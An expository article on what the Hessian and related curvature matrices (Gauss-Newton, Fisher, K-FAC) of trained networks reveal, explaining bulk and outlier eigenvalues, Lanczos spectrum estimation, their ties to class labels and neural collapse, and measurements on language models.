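# What Hessian Bulk and Outlier Eigenvalues Reveal About Which Learned Behaviours Are Shared

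## What the Hessian measures in a trained network

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. In a trained network, moving the weights along an eigenvector with a large positive eigenvalue raises the loss steeply, while moving them along one with an eigenvalue near zero hardly changes it. Most of the eigenvalues lie in a bulk near zero, and a few outliers lie far outside it.

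A single language model can recite a software licence, add two-digit numbers and follow an unfamiliar argument. Each of these is a behaviour, meaning a regularity in the network's outputs over some class of inputs. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out an identifiable piece of computation. Some behaviours may rely on circuits that the network uses for nearly every input, and others on circuits that it uses for only a few. Whether researchers can distinguish these behaviours using the eigenvalues of a matrix depends on what the matrix measures and on which matrix they compute, which for language models is seldom the Hessian itself.

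### Loss, gradient and curvature

Write θ for the list of all N weights and L(θ) for the loss averaged over a dataset. For a language model the usual loss is cross-entropy: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. The gradient ∇L is the list of the N first derivatives, the slope of the loss in each weight. The Hessian H is an N × N table. Its entry in row i and column j says how much the slope in weight i changes as weight j moves. For a small step δ,

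L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇Lᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Near a minimum the gradient is almost zero, so the last term determines how much a step changes the loss. An eigenvector of H is a direction v that H only stretches or shrinks, so that Hv = λv, where λ is its eigenvalue. Since H is symmetric, it has N eigenvectors at right angles to one another. From a minimum, a step of length ε along one of them raises the loss by about ½λε².

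A simple example is the loss L = ½(10x² + 0.1y²), which has two weights and a minimum at x = y = 0. The gradient is (10x, 0.1y). Differentiating again gives a Hessian with 10 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its eigenvectors lie along the x and y axes, with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1. A step of length 1 from the minimum along x raises the loss by ½ × 10 = 5. The same step along y raises it by 0.05, a hundredth as much, so the x direction is called sharp and the y direction flat. Curvature is how fast the loss bends along a direction, and along an eigenvector it equals the eigenvalue.

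In a real network, the eigenvectors almost never line up with single weights. If the sharp direction in the example ran along the line x = y instead, and the flat one at right angles to it, the Hessian would have 5.05 in both diagonal entries and 4.95 in the other two. Each weight would look equally sharp when varied alone, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount would leave the loss almost unchanged. A sharp or flat direction generally involves changing many weights at once, so inspecting them one at a time won't reveal it.

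Because the loss is an average over examples, each Hessian eigenvalue λ is the average of the individual examples' curvatures along its eigenvector v. In a dataset of a thousand examples, an eigenvalue of 1 may come from a curvature of 1 on every example, or from a curvature of 1,000 on one example and zero on the rest. The spectrum (the full set of eigenvalues) therefore can't show by itself which learned behaviours are shared.

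The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has 49 billion billion entries, and Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, call the matrix intractable for any but the smallest models. But a computer can multiply the Hessian by a chosen vector without storing the matrix, and the Lanczos method estimates the spectrum from a series of such products. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, used this method on a language model with 168 million weights. Each estimate took 1,200 products, and the stored vectors for one checkpoint filled about 750 gigabytes across 16 H100 processors.

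### The Gauss-Newton matrix and the error-weighted term

The loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs. In a classifier or language model these are raw scores, one per option, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. Applying the chain rule twice splits the Hessian into a sum:

H = average of JᵀSJ + average of Σⱼ eⱼ∇²fⱼ

Both averages run over the examples. J holds the first derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights, and S holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. The j-th score is fⱼ, and eⱼ is the derivative of the loss with respect to fⱼ. With softmax and cross-entropy, eⱼ is the model's error on option j, which is the probability it assigns to j, minus 1 if j is the right answer.

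The average of JᵀSJ is the Gauss-Newton matrix. It would equal the Hessian if the scores were linear in the weights. It has no negative eigenvalues when the loss is convex in the scores, as the usual losses are. The remaining term of the Hessian contains the curvature of the network function, weighted by the errors.

A network with one weight in each of two layers shows how much the error-weighted term can matter. Let the output be the product w₁w₂, the target 1 and the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². At w₁ = w₂ = 1 the error is zero, so the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix are equal, with eigenvalue 2 for moving both weights together and 0 for moving them in opposite directions. At w₁ = w₂ = 0.5 the error is −0.75. The Gauss-Newton matrix has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0 for these two directions, while the Hessian has −0.25 and 0.75, so the direction that is flat in the Gauss-Newton matrix is the sharp one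 in the Hessian. The network has no activation function, so this difference comes entirely from multiplying one layer's weight by the next.

In the standard account, the error-weighted term is small when the errors are small. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, bound the gap between the two matrices by a quantity that shrinks with the total error and reaches zero when the model fits every example perfectly.

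Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, separated the Hessian into the Gauss-Newton matrix and the error-weighted term for several image classifiers, including one with 28 million weights, and tracked both through training. The error-weighted term was never negligible compared with the Gauss-Newton matrix, and was sometimes larger. The Hessian's outlier eigenvalues appeared at about the same values in the Gauss-Newton matrix but were absent from the error-weighted term, which supplied most of the bulk.

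An example with two options suggests why a good fit need not bring the Gauss-Newton matrix closer to the Hessian in relative terms. If the model gives the right option probability p, the error has size 1 − p and the factor S in the Gauss-Newton matrix is p(1 − p). At p = 0.99, these are 0.01 and 0.0099. Under cross-entropy, both shrink together as the model grows more confident, so the gap between the matrices can shrink in absolute size while staying large relative to the matrices themselves.

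Meterez and colleagues provide the best direct comparison for language models. They trained a model on 3 billion tokens and estimated the spectra of the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix at several points in training. The largest eigenvalues agreed at every batch size they tried, but the smaller ones agreed less well. In the tail, the fitted eigenvalues fall off roughly as rank to the power −0.96 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and −0.65 for the Hessian. The Hessian also had negative eigenvalues, which the Gauss-Newton matrix cannot have. Substituting one matrix for the other therefore seems safest for the sharpest directions and most doubtful for the flat ones, where any narrowly used machinery might lie. Even for the largest eigenvalues, agreement does not prove that the eigenvectors point the same way.

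The same experiments indicate how far from the current weights a quadratic approximation holds. Meterez and colleagues replaced the true loss with a quadratic built on the Gauss-Newton matrix and continued training on it. When they started a tenth of the way through training, the quadratic predicted the fall in the true loss to within 10% for at most 0.3% of the training budget. When they started at nine tenths, it did so for between 8.4% and 10% of the budget, and 10% was the most the test allowed. Late in training, then, curvature describes the loss over more than an infinitesimal neighbourhood, but an edit that deletes a whole direction from the weights may still move them well outside the region where the approximation holds.

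### The Fisher matrix and the empirical Fisher

The Fisher matrix starts from the model's predictions and leaves the right answers out. For each input x, draw a label y from the probabilities that the model itself predicts, take the gradient of the log-probability of that label, and multiply this gradient by its own transpose to get an N × N matrix. Averaging over inputs and draws gives

F = E[∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ], with y drawn from the model.

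F measures how strongly small changes in the weights affect the model's predictions. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, expands the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, between the predictions before and after a small weight change δ. The result is ½δᵀFδ, plus terms of third order and higher. A large Fisher eigenvalue therefore marks a direction in which a small weight change alters the predictions substantially, whether or not they are correct. This arguably makes F the more natural quantity for a question about machinery, since machinery in use ought to affect wrong outputs as well as right ones.

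The Fisher matrix and the Gauss-Newton matrix are the same for softmax with cross-entropy and for squared error, the cases that matter most here. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) derive this in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*. For softmax, let the vector p hold the predicted probabilities for one input. The second derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the scores is S = diag(p) − ppᵀ, whatever the label. The gradient with respect to the scores is p minus a vector with a 1 in the label's place, so it changes with the label. But the average of that gradient times its transpose, over labels drawn from p, is also S. The Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices therefore both have S between Jᵀ and J, which makes them equal. Martens adds the condition that the softmax must count as part of the loss, not as the network's last layer.

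Martens also shows that F is the average Hessian of the loss when the labels come from the model, whereas H is the average Hessian when they come from the data. The error-weighted term can therefore also be small if the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, because its errors on any given kind of input then average out to zero over enough data, however large each one is. Language models never predict text perfectly, so this averaging may partly explain why the largest eigenvalues agree so well in them.

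The KL divergence depends only on the predictions, but F and the other matrices also depend on how the weights encode them. In the two-layer example, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.5 produce the same output as w₁ = w₂ = 1, yet the top eigenvalue is 4.25 instead of 2. Eigenvalue sizes are therefore a poor basis for comparing two networks, and rescaling one network's layers against each other can change even the ranking of its eigenvalues.

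The empirical Fisher uses the same formula as the Fisher matrix, but takes the labels from the dataset instead of the model. Kunstner and colleagues argue that the name is misleading because the empirical Fisher is not a sampling estimate of the Fisher matrix. The two matrices become close only if the model can represent the true distribution and has seen enough data for its capacity, and large networks rarely meet both conditions.

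With two options, the empirical Fisher can be a poor substitute for the Fisher matrix because it weights examples differently. Each example contributes the gradient of the score times its own transpose, multiplied by p(1 − p) in the Fisher matrix and by (1 − p)² in the empirical Fisher, where p is the probability the model gives to the dataset's label.

| Probability on the dataset's label | Factor in the Fisher matrix | Factor in the empirical Fisher |
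|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |

Examples that the model has memorized contribute almost nothing to the empirical Fisher, which is dominated by examples the model gets badly wrong. The contrast is even sharper under squared error. Martens gives an example with a single weight θ and loss ½θ², in which the Hessian and the Fisher matrix both equal 1 everywhere, while the empirical Fisher equals θ² and vanishes at the minimum. The choice of matrix therefore matters when looking for traces of memorized data, but it may not be clear from a study's terminology. Kunstner and colleagues found the empirical Fisher so common that some papers just call it the Fisher. They add that saving computation is a poor reason to substitute it for the true Fisher, because drawing one label from the model per input gives an unbiased estimate of the true matrix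 with the same amount of computation.

### K-FAC

The Fisher matrix has as many entries as the Hessian, so large models call for a further shortcut. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, devised the one that now dominates, K-FAC, as a way to speed up training. Consider one layer, which multiplies a vector of incoming activations a by a weight matrix W. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, then the gradient with respect to W is gaᵀ. This layer's block of the Fisher matrix is therefore the average of ggᵀ ⊗ aaᵀ. The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which replaces every entry of the left-hand matrix with that entry times the whole right-hand matrix. K-FAC averages the two factors separately:

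F ≈ G ⊗ A, where G = E[ggᵀ] and A = E[aaᵀ].

A is the covariance of the activations and G the covariance of the gradients, both taken without subtracting the mean. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 40 million weights, so its exact Fisher block has 1.6 quadrillion entries, while A and G together have 116 million.

If u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, and v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, then u ⊗ v is an eigenvector of G ⊗ A with eigenvalue λμ. Rearranged into the shape of W, this eigenvector is the matrix uvᵀ, which has rank one, meaning that its rows are all multiples of a single vector, v. It takes the part of the input along v and sends it to the output along u. If G has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and A has eigenvalues 3 and 0.5, the layer's four curvatures are 12, 3, 2 and 0.5. Multiplying eigenvalues in this way can rank every eigenvector of a large layer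 by curvature, whereas methods built on matrix-vector products resolve mainly the largest eigenvalues.

This approximation is inexact because the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. Martens and Grosse call it "a major approximation" and doubt that any realistic assumptions would make it exact. They compared it with the exact Fisher matrix in a small digit classifier with hidden layers of 20 units, and found that it captured the coarse structure fairly well.

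K-FAC loses the pairing between particular inputs and particular outputs. Suppose half of the examples activate v₁ and have gradients along u₁, while the other half activate v₂ and have gradients along u₂, all of unit length. The exact Fisher block has curvature ½ on u₁v₁ᵀ, ½ on u₂v₂ᵀ and none on the crossed pairs. K-FAC gives all four pairs ¼, so the total is correct but half of it is on crossed pairs that no example uses. This averaging could blur a memorized item that ties one unusual input pattern to one specific output. In its usual form, K-FAC also ignores interactions between layers, so none of its eigenvectors can represent a mechanism that spans several layers.

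Most studies of curvature in language models measure the Fisher matrix or K-FAC rather than the Hessian. The spectra of Meterez and colleagues are an exception. Merullo and colleagues wanted the whole spectrum of a 7-billion-parameter model, not just its top, so they used K-FAC and computed A and G from about 20 million tokens of text. They drew the labels from the model, so the result approximates the true Fisher matrix rather than the empirical one. In such work, a "low-curvature direction" is a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix for which λμ is small. This can happen because the loss hardly responds to the layer's output along u, or because the inputs in the sample seldom have much of a component along v, even if the output would respond strongly to inputs that did.

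## Bulk and outliers in measured spectra, and what the outliers encode

K-FAC makes it practical to compute a whole spectrum, but only for an approximation of the matrix. Researchers who want the spectrum of the Hessian itself have to estimate it from a limited number of matrix-vector products, and the familiar picture of a bulk with a few outliers comes from such estimates. Both terms are informal. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, defines the bulk as eigenvalues whose histogram seems to follow a continuous distribution, and outliers as eigenvalues that each stand apart from the others. The number of outliers therefore depends partly on how finely the method resolves the histogram.

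### Estimating a spectrum too large to store

Computing a Hessian-vector product takes two rounds of differentiation. The first gives the gradient ∇L. The second differentiates the dot product of ∇L and a fixed vector v with respect to the weights. The result is exactly Hv, and computing it takes about as much memory as computing a gradient. In the earlier example with L = ½(10x² + 0.1y²), the gradient is (10x, 0.1y). Its dot product with v = (1, 1) is 10x + 0.1y, whose derivatives are (10, 0.1). Multiplying by H again gives (100, 0.01). Each product tilts the vector further towards the sharp direction, so methods that use these products repeatedly find the largest eigenvalues first.

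The Lanczos method makes better use of the products by keeping what is new in each one:

1. Start from a random vector q₁ of length 1.
2. Compute Hq₁ and record its component along q₁ as α₁.
3. Subtract that component, record the length of the remainder as β₁, and rescale the remainder to length 1 to get q₂.
4. Continue from q₂ in the same way, subtracting the components along all earlier vectors.

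After m steps, the α values on the diagonal and the β values on either side form an m × m matrix T, which is small enough to solve exactly. Its eigenvalues, called Ritz values, approximate eigenvalues of H. In the two-weight example, starting from (1, 1) rescaled to length 1, the first step gives α₁ = 5.05 and β₁ = 4.95, and the second gives α₂ = 5.05. T then has eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, the same as H. Stopping after one step would have given only 5.05, which is the average of the two and not an eigenvalue of H.

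Lanczos quadrature then turns the Ritz values into a histogram. For each Ritz value, the squared first entry of the corresponding eigenvector of T estimates the share of the starting vector that lies along eigenvectors of H with nearby eigenvalues. A random starting vector has, on average, an equal share, 1/N, along each of the N eigenvectors of H, so multiplying the estimated share by N gives approximately how many eigenvalues the Ritz value represents. In a model with 168 million weights, a Ritz value with a share of 0.001 represents about 168,000 eigenvalues.

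With too few steps, one Ritz value represents eigenvalues of very different sizes. Meterez and colleagues give the rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. Ten steps would reach a hundredth of the largest eigenvalue, and their 1,200 steps reach roughly a millionth. Ten steps also return at most ten Ritz values, so they can't reveal more than ten outliers.

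Too few steps can create false structure as well as hide real structure. Papyan found an apparent gap between eigenvalues of 0.00001 and 0.0001 in the spectrum of a network trained on 13 images per class, and attributed it to an insufficient number of steps. Rounding errors gradually make the vectors less orthogonal, and the method then returns "ghost" eigenvalues, which are extra copies of ones it has already found. Papyan accepted the ghosts in order to store only three vectors at a time, after checking on artificial matrices that the method still estimated the overall density well. Meterez and colleagues found that accuracy deteriorated after about 100 steps at any numerical precision, so they stored every vector and repeatedly restored orthogonality. In tests on artificial spectra with known eigenvalues, their estimates stayed close to the true values deep into the tail.

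### Outliers and class labels in image classifiers

Researchers first saw the bulk-and-outlier pattern in networks small enough for exact calculation. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, studied networks with thousands of weights, some trained on artificial clusters of points and others on handwritten digits. Adding parameters while keeping the data fixed only changed the scale of the bulk. Only the outliers changed when they kept the number of parameters fixed and changed the data, for instance by adding clusters or making them harder to separate. The number of outliers often equalled the number of classes.

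The outliers depend on what the network has to learn, which gives some reason to look for learned behaviour in them. But their number is tied to the number of classes, which is a property of the labels. A network could compute those labels by general rules or by recalling individual images and still have the same number of outliers.

Papyan showed that the pattern persists in much larger image classifiers. On several standard datasets, VGG11 had about as many outliers as classes in the Hessians of both the training and the test loss. In the split described earlier, the outliers are in the Gauss-Newton matrix and most of the bulk is in the error-weighted term. This split was less clear on test images, where the Gauss-Newton matrix also had a bulk, about the same size as the Hessian's. The origin of the bulk therefore depends partly on whether the researcher measures it on training or test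 examples, even when the weights are the same.

To explain the outliers, Papyan took the Gauss-Newton matrix apart according to class. Because it equals the Fisher matrix for these classifiers, one can write it as a sum over all possible labels instead of drawing labels from the model. Take image i of class c, and let g(i, c, c′) be the gradient that the image would produce if its label were c′. A picture of a cat has one such gradient for the label "cat", another for "dog", and so on. With n images in each of C classes,

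G = (1/nC) Σ p(i, c, c′) g(i, c, c′) g(i, c, c′)ᵀ,

where p(i, c, c′) is the probability that the model gives to label c′ for that image.

The next step is to average the gradients in stages. Averaging over all images of class c with assumed label c′ gives a cross-class mean, such as the average gradient of cat pictures treated as dogs. Averaging these over the wrong labels c′ gives a class mean, and averaging the class means gives a global mean. In Papyan's account, each level of averaging explains a different part of the spectrum:

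| Pattern in the gradients | Part of the spectrum | Number of eigenvalues | With 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global mean | Largest outlier | 1 | 1 |
| Differences between class means | Other large outliers | C − 1 | 9 |
| Differences between assumed labels within a class | "Mini-bulk" | C(C − 1) | 90 |
| Differences between images with the same class and assumed label | Main bulk | The rest | The rest |

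The numbers for the mini-bulk are approximate. Papyan's decomposition puts gradients for the correct label in a separate term, which almost vanishes by the end of training. This leaves C² − 2C eigenvalues in the mini-bulk, or 80 for ten classes.

A small calculation shows why one outlier lies beyond the others. Suppose the ten class means all have length 1 and each pair has a dot product of 0.1. The average of their outer products has one eigenvalue of 0.19, along the global mean, and nine of 0.09, so even this slight overlap makes one eigenvalue more than twice as large as the rest.

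Papyan tested the account by subtracting one component at a time from the Gauss-Newton matrix of VGG11, trained on 136 images per class from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Removing the class means eliminated the large outliers, removing the cross-class differences eliminated the mini-bulk, and removing the differences between individual images eliminated the main bulk. This is stronger evidence than a matching count, which could be a coincidence.

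In the same experiment, however, the mini-bulk lay below the main bulk. The cross-class differences, which are averaged over all the images in a class, produced smaller eigenvalues than the differences between single images. The gap between the two bulks widened during training and narrowed as the number of images grew. The large outliers reflected patterns common to many images, but below them, common patterns did not have larger eigenvalues than individual ones.

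### Why the number of classes keeps appearing

The class structure can arise from a simple regularity in the network's derivatives. In *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, Fort and Ganguli (2019) examined the gradient of each class score with respect to the weights. They found that the gradients of any one score, such as the score for "cat", point in similar directions across inputs, while the gradients of different scores are almost at right angles. Their simplified model drops the error-weighted term. This is reasonable for the outliers, because Papyan found no outliers in that term, but not for the bulk.

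When the gradients of score k cluster, each can be written as a common vector c_k plus a remainder that varies by input. In the average of JᵀSJ over the dataset, the contributions of the common vectors add up and produce outliers, while the remainders point in many different directions and spread their curvature thinly. With K classes, the common part has at most K − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, because raising every score by the same amount leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. This may be why some studies count K − 1 outliers.

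Fort and Ganguli found the clusters in both fully connected and convolutional networks at every stage of training they examined, including initialization, so the clusters do not depend on the network having learned anything. However, *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) notes that the outliers are fewer or smaller at the start of training and in networks deliberately trained to predict at random. One explanation consistent with both findings is that the network's structure determines the directions and training increases the curvature along them.

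Garrod and Keating (2024), in *Unifying Low Dimensional Observations in Deep Learning*, derive the outliers from neural collapse. This is a tendency of classifiers, late in training, to map all inputs of a class to almost the same internal activations, with different classes evenly spread out. In deep neural collapse, this happens in intermediate layers too. Garrod and Keating replace the early part of the network with activations that training can set freely for each example, and follow it with several linear layers trained on squared error. The Hessian of one of these layers is then exactly

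AᵀA ⊗ average of hhᵀ,

where h is the layer's input and A is the product of all the later weight matrices. K-FAC's factorization, usually an approximation, is exact in this model.

If deep collapse is complete, the inputs h take only K values, one per class, all of equal length and at right angles to each other. The average of hhᵀ then has K equal non-zero eigenvalues, and so does AᵀA. Their Kronecker product has K² equal non-zero eigenvalues, one for each way of pairing a class's mean activation at the layer's input with a class's mean activation at its output. In Papyan's decomposition, K of these belong to the class term and K(K − 1) to the cross-class term, and the within-class term disappears. The model doesn't reproduce the gap between the large outliers and the mini-bulk, because all K² eigenvalues are equal. Garrod and Keating attribute this to squared error, and treat cross-entropy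 separately. They also show, under further assumptions, that the Hessian of the full network has the same pattern apart from scaling and noise.

High curvature along a direction is evidence that the network is sensitive to a change there, but the derivation shows that the network need not contain a mechanism there. At the same solution, the layer's weight matrix contains only the K matched pairs, which map, for example, the input activations for "cat" to the output activations for "cat". The other K² − K sharp directions are mismatched pairs, such as cat to dog, and the weight matrix has no component along them. With ten classes, that is 90 of the 100 outliers. These directions are sharp because adding such a connection would spoil the predictions.

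The model derives the outliers from the classes alone. It also leaves out how a network recognizes a cat, because it replaces the early layers, where that happens, with freely adjustable numbers.

Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, describe the influence of the labels more exactly. They study networks with any number of linear layers, trained on squared error, and use the Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the Hessian. The number of non-zero eigenvalues is at most the square of the narrowest layer's width if consecutive layers are balanced, meaning roughly that they have the same singular values and line up with each other. For a network with ten outputs and wide hidden layers, the limit is 100, the same as K² in the collapse model.

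If the inputs also have equal variance in every direction and the network fits the labels perfectly, the largest eigenvalue is

λ₁ = L s^(1/L) α^(1 − 1/L),

where L is the number of layers, s is the inputs' variance in each direction, and α is the fraction of examples in the largest class. With four layers and s = 1, ten equally common classes give λ₁ ≈ 0.71. Raising one class to half the dataset gives λ₁ ≈ 2.38, more than three times as much. Nothing about the network's method has to change for this to happen. It only has to see one label more often.

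Singh and colleagues then dropped their assumptions one at a time. Sharpness still rose with the share of the largest class when they used a standard, unbalanced initialization, and also when they added a non-linear activation function. The relationship broke down as soon as they used raw inputs, whose variance differs between directions. In real data, the largest eigenvalue thus depends on both the labels and the geometry of the inputs, so neither can be inferred from it alone.

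*Depth, Not Data* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deep linear network can have two groups of non-zero eigenvalues even when its inputs and targets are perfectly balanced. The eigenvalues in the upper group are larger by a factor equal to the number of layers. In the simplest version, the upper group contains changes that link an input direction the network uses to an output direction it uses. Every layer can make such a change, so all L layers contribute to its curvature. If the network uses only one of the two directions, only the first or the last layer contributes. In simulations with two to seven layers, the gap closely matched the prediction. This gap is tiny compared with those in real classifiers, so depth can't be the main reason for their outliers. But the result shows that an eigenvalue can be large because more layers can make the same change, rather than because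 more inputs depend on it.

### Moving a classifier along its outliers

If outliers encode differences between classes, shifting the weights along their eigenvectors should help some classes and harm others. Vigna and Bontemps (2026), in *Hessian Surgery*, tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23.6 million weights, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The Hessian's largest eigenvalues were 828.6, 577.8, 310.7, 243.5, 153.2, 112.5, 58.9 and 20.5, while the median in the bulk was 0.0134. A ninth value was close to zero and a tenth was −1.1.

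Vigna and Bontemps treat this as support for the expected nine outliers, one fewer than the number of classes, but only eight are clear. They ran ten Lanczos steps, which by the rule of thumb resolve eigenvalues down to about 8, so the ninth and tenth values carry little information. They suggest that the ninth belongs to the global mean of the gradients, but in Papyan's account the global mean produces the largest outlier, not the smallest. They also estimated the Hessian from only 128 images. The top eigenvalue varied by a factor of about 1.5 between runs, and the nine leading directions differed from those computed with 512 images by an average angle of 24 degrees.

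Accuracy on every class was measured after moving the weights a distance of 0.02 forwards and backwards along each leading eigenvector. Moving one way along the sharpest eigenvector improved accuracy on cats, frogs and dogs, and reduced it on planes and horses. Along the second, accuracy on dogs and deer changed in opposite directions, as did accuracy on cats and dogs along the fourth. Each of these directions shifted the balance between several classes, as the theory of contrasts between class means would suggest.

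They then searched for a combination of these directions that would help the weak classes without harming the strong ones much. Accuracy on cats rose by 7.5 percentage points from 68.6%. The standard deviation between classes fell from 8.57 to 5.52 points, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

The change in outputs along these directions is unsurprising. Under the quadratic approximation, a step of 0.02 along the sharpest eigenvector raises the loss by about 0.17, while the same step along a typical bulk direction raises it by about 0.000003. The pattern of which classes change together is more informative. It shows that the sharp directions control the boundaries between labels, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the same features to recognize a cat and a dog.

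For comparison, Vigna and Bontemps took 20 steps of size 0.1 at right angles to the leading eigenvectors. The loss changed by less than 0.001, and no class's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points. They conclude that information about the classes is concentrated in nine directions. Finding out what the low-curvature directions encode requires a different kind of test, because a class's accuracy could easily miss a change on a few images, and one path samples very little of a space with more than 23 million dimensions.

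### Spectra of language models

A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each token in its vocabulary. If the explanation for image classifiers carries over, its Hessian should have thousands of outliers, and they should lie near the output.

Meterez and colleagues provide the most detailed test. Their model has 150 million weights, not counting the layers that convert tokens to internal vectors and back. Its vocabulary of 8,192 tokens kept those layers to 10% of all weights, which is closer to the proportion in much larger models. The 50,257-token vocabulary of GPT-2, an older language model, would have raised that to 40%. They trained versions with 1, 64 and 1,024 text sequences per update. They computed each matrix-vector product over 10 million tokens, and using 100 million made no significant difference.

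They also examined the curvature as rescaled by the optimizer. Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, divides each weight's step by a measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients. Dividing the Hessian by the same quantities gives the preconditioned Hessian, whose eigenvalues depend on recent training as well as on the model and the data.

At batch sizes of 1 and 64, the spectrum split at around the 8,192nd eigenvalue, and 8,192 is also the vocabulary size. The eigenvectors above the split lay largely in the unembedding layer, which converts the model's final internal vector into a score for each token. This pattern is the language-model counterpart of one outlier per class, and Meterez and colleagues connect it to neural collapse. The 1,200 Ritz values are too few to identify 8,192 eigenvalues individually, so the position of the split comes from estimated shares of the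 eigenvalues.

At a batch size of 1,024, the concentration in the unembedding layer disappeared. Meterez and colleagues suggest that this layer's curvature lines up with individual weights, so Adam's weight-by-weight rescaling can cancel it when batches are large but only partly when they are small. If so, batch size can determine whether the same kind of layer dominates the top of the preconditioned spectrum, even when its job is unchanged.

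The eigenvalues below the head formed a power-law tail. Between about the 100,000th and the 10 millionth eigenvalue, the curves for all three batch sizes nearly coincided when multiplied by a constant, most clearly for the Gauss-Newton matrix. Adam's rescaling did not change their shape. The estimated eigenvectors were spread over all types of layer, roughly in proportion to the number of weights in each.

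A Ritz value in the tail stands for many eigenvalues, and its vector is a blend of many eigenvectors. Even if every true eigenvector lay in a single layer, a blend of thousands could still be spread over all the layers. The measurement shows where the low curvature lies on average. It does not resolve individual directions, so it cannot establish that the tail consists of mechanisms spanning the whole network.

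The most extreme eigenvalues had another origin. At a batch size of 1,024, the preconditioned Hessian had very large positive and negative outliers whose eigenvectors lay entirely in the mlp.up layers, which read from the model's main internal vector and feed its individual neurons. Meterez and colleagues hypothesize that some of these neurons are nearly dead, meaning they almost never activate. Their weights would then receive almost no gradient, and Adam's measure of gradient size would shrink towards zero. Preconditioning divides the curvature by this measure, so even a small curvature can give an enormous eigenvalue. For example, 0.001 divided by 0.000001 is 1,000.

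Rare tokens can have a similar effect. While a token is absent from the training text, Adam's running average of squared gradients for its weights decays, so the token's return can cause a very large step. In a test of training stability, almost every run diverged after a single spike until Meterez and colleagues left out the 1% of sequences with the most extreme preconditioned curvature. If rare tokens are the cause, as they propose, some of the sharpest directions in a preconditioned spectrum belong to parts of the model that are rarely used, whereas treating outliers as shared would imply that those parts are widely used.

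Outliers depend on the data used for the measurement as well as on the weights. In trained models, *HessFormer* (2025), which introduced software for estimating the spectra of large language models, found no outliers with random data but did find them with real news text, and found more as the sample grew. The number of outliers may grow only in small samples, since Meterez and colleagues saw no such change between 10 million and 100 million tokens.

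Estimates for much larger models are far coarser. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the spectrum of an open-weight OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters. They ran ten Lanczos steps on 64-token passages without reorthogonalizing the vectors. Ten Ritz values can show roughly how far the spectrum extends, but not a head with thousands of eigenvalues or the shape of a tail. The most negative eigenvalues were very large in magnitude, which they take as a sign that the model had not memorized the text. This inference is weak because the error-weighted term can produce negative eigenvalues whenever predictions are imperfect, whether or not the cause is a failure to memorize. Granziol and Juarev call the plot "only indicative" because they do not know what the model was trained on.

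Their tests on a smaller model, Pythia-160M, show that outliers can also be missing because of numerical error. To save memory and communication between processors, they approximate Hv by moving the weights a small distance ε in each direction along v and comparing the two gradients. Clear outliers appeared when ε was between 0.0001 and 0.001, and within that range, using 30 times as much text barely changed the result. At 0.00001 and at 0.01, the outliers vanished and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

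Granziol and Juarev also measured the error from treating each layer separately, as K-FAC usually does. They multiplied the Hessian of a 600-million-parameter model by random vectors, with and without the interactions between layers. Leaving out the interactions caused an average relative error of 94%. In a model fine-tuned to write code, the two resulting vectors had almost unrelated directions. An eigenvector from a layer-by-layer method may therefore be quite different from any eigenvector of the full Hessian, even when its eigenvalue is large.

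### What inputs share through an outlier

Suppose a language model completes both an addition and a date with the token "7". Both predictions depend on the weights that produce the score for "7", so both can contribute curvature to the same direction in the unembedding layer. But the model may have computed the sum with a general procedure and recalled the date from a single document. In that case, the direction is shared in the sense that the outputs on many inputs are sensitive to it, but the two computations share only their last step.

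The largest eigenvalues can even come from parameters that do no computation on the input. *Flatland* (2026) considers classifiers trained on squared error whose last layer has a bias for each class, a number added to that class's score regardless of the input. With K classes, the loss has curvature 2/K along each of the K biases, so the largest eigenvalue of the whole Hessian can't be lower than 2/K. At the flattest solutions in its experiments, the top K eigenvalues all equalled 2/K, and the biases alone can account for all of them. Every input contributes equally to this curvature, so these directions are shared as widely as any direction can be, but moving along them only shifts the scores by a constant.

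Holding the output layer fixed and computing the spectrum for the remaining weights would remove the biases and the unembedding directions, but not the influence of the labels, because in Garrod and Keating's model the intermediate layers also have outliers built from class means. To find out whether inputs share anything more than their labels, one has to compare the curvature of individual inputs that have the same label but require different computations.

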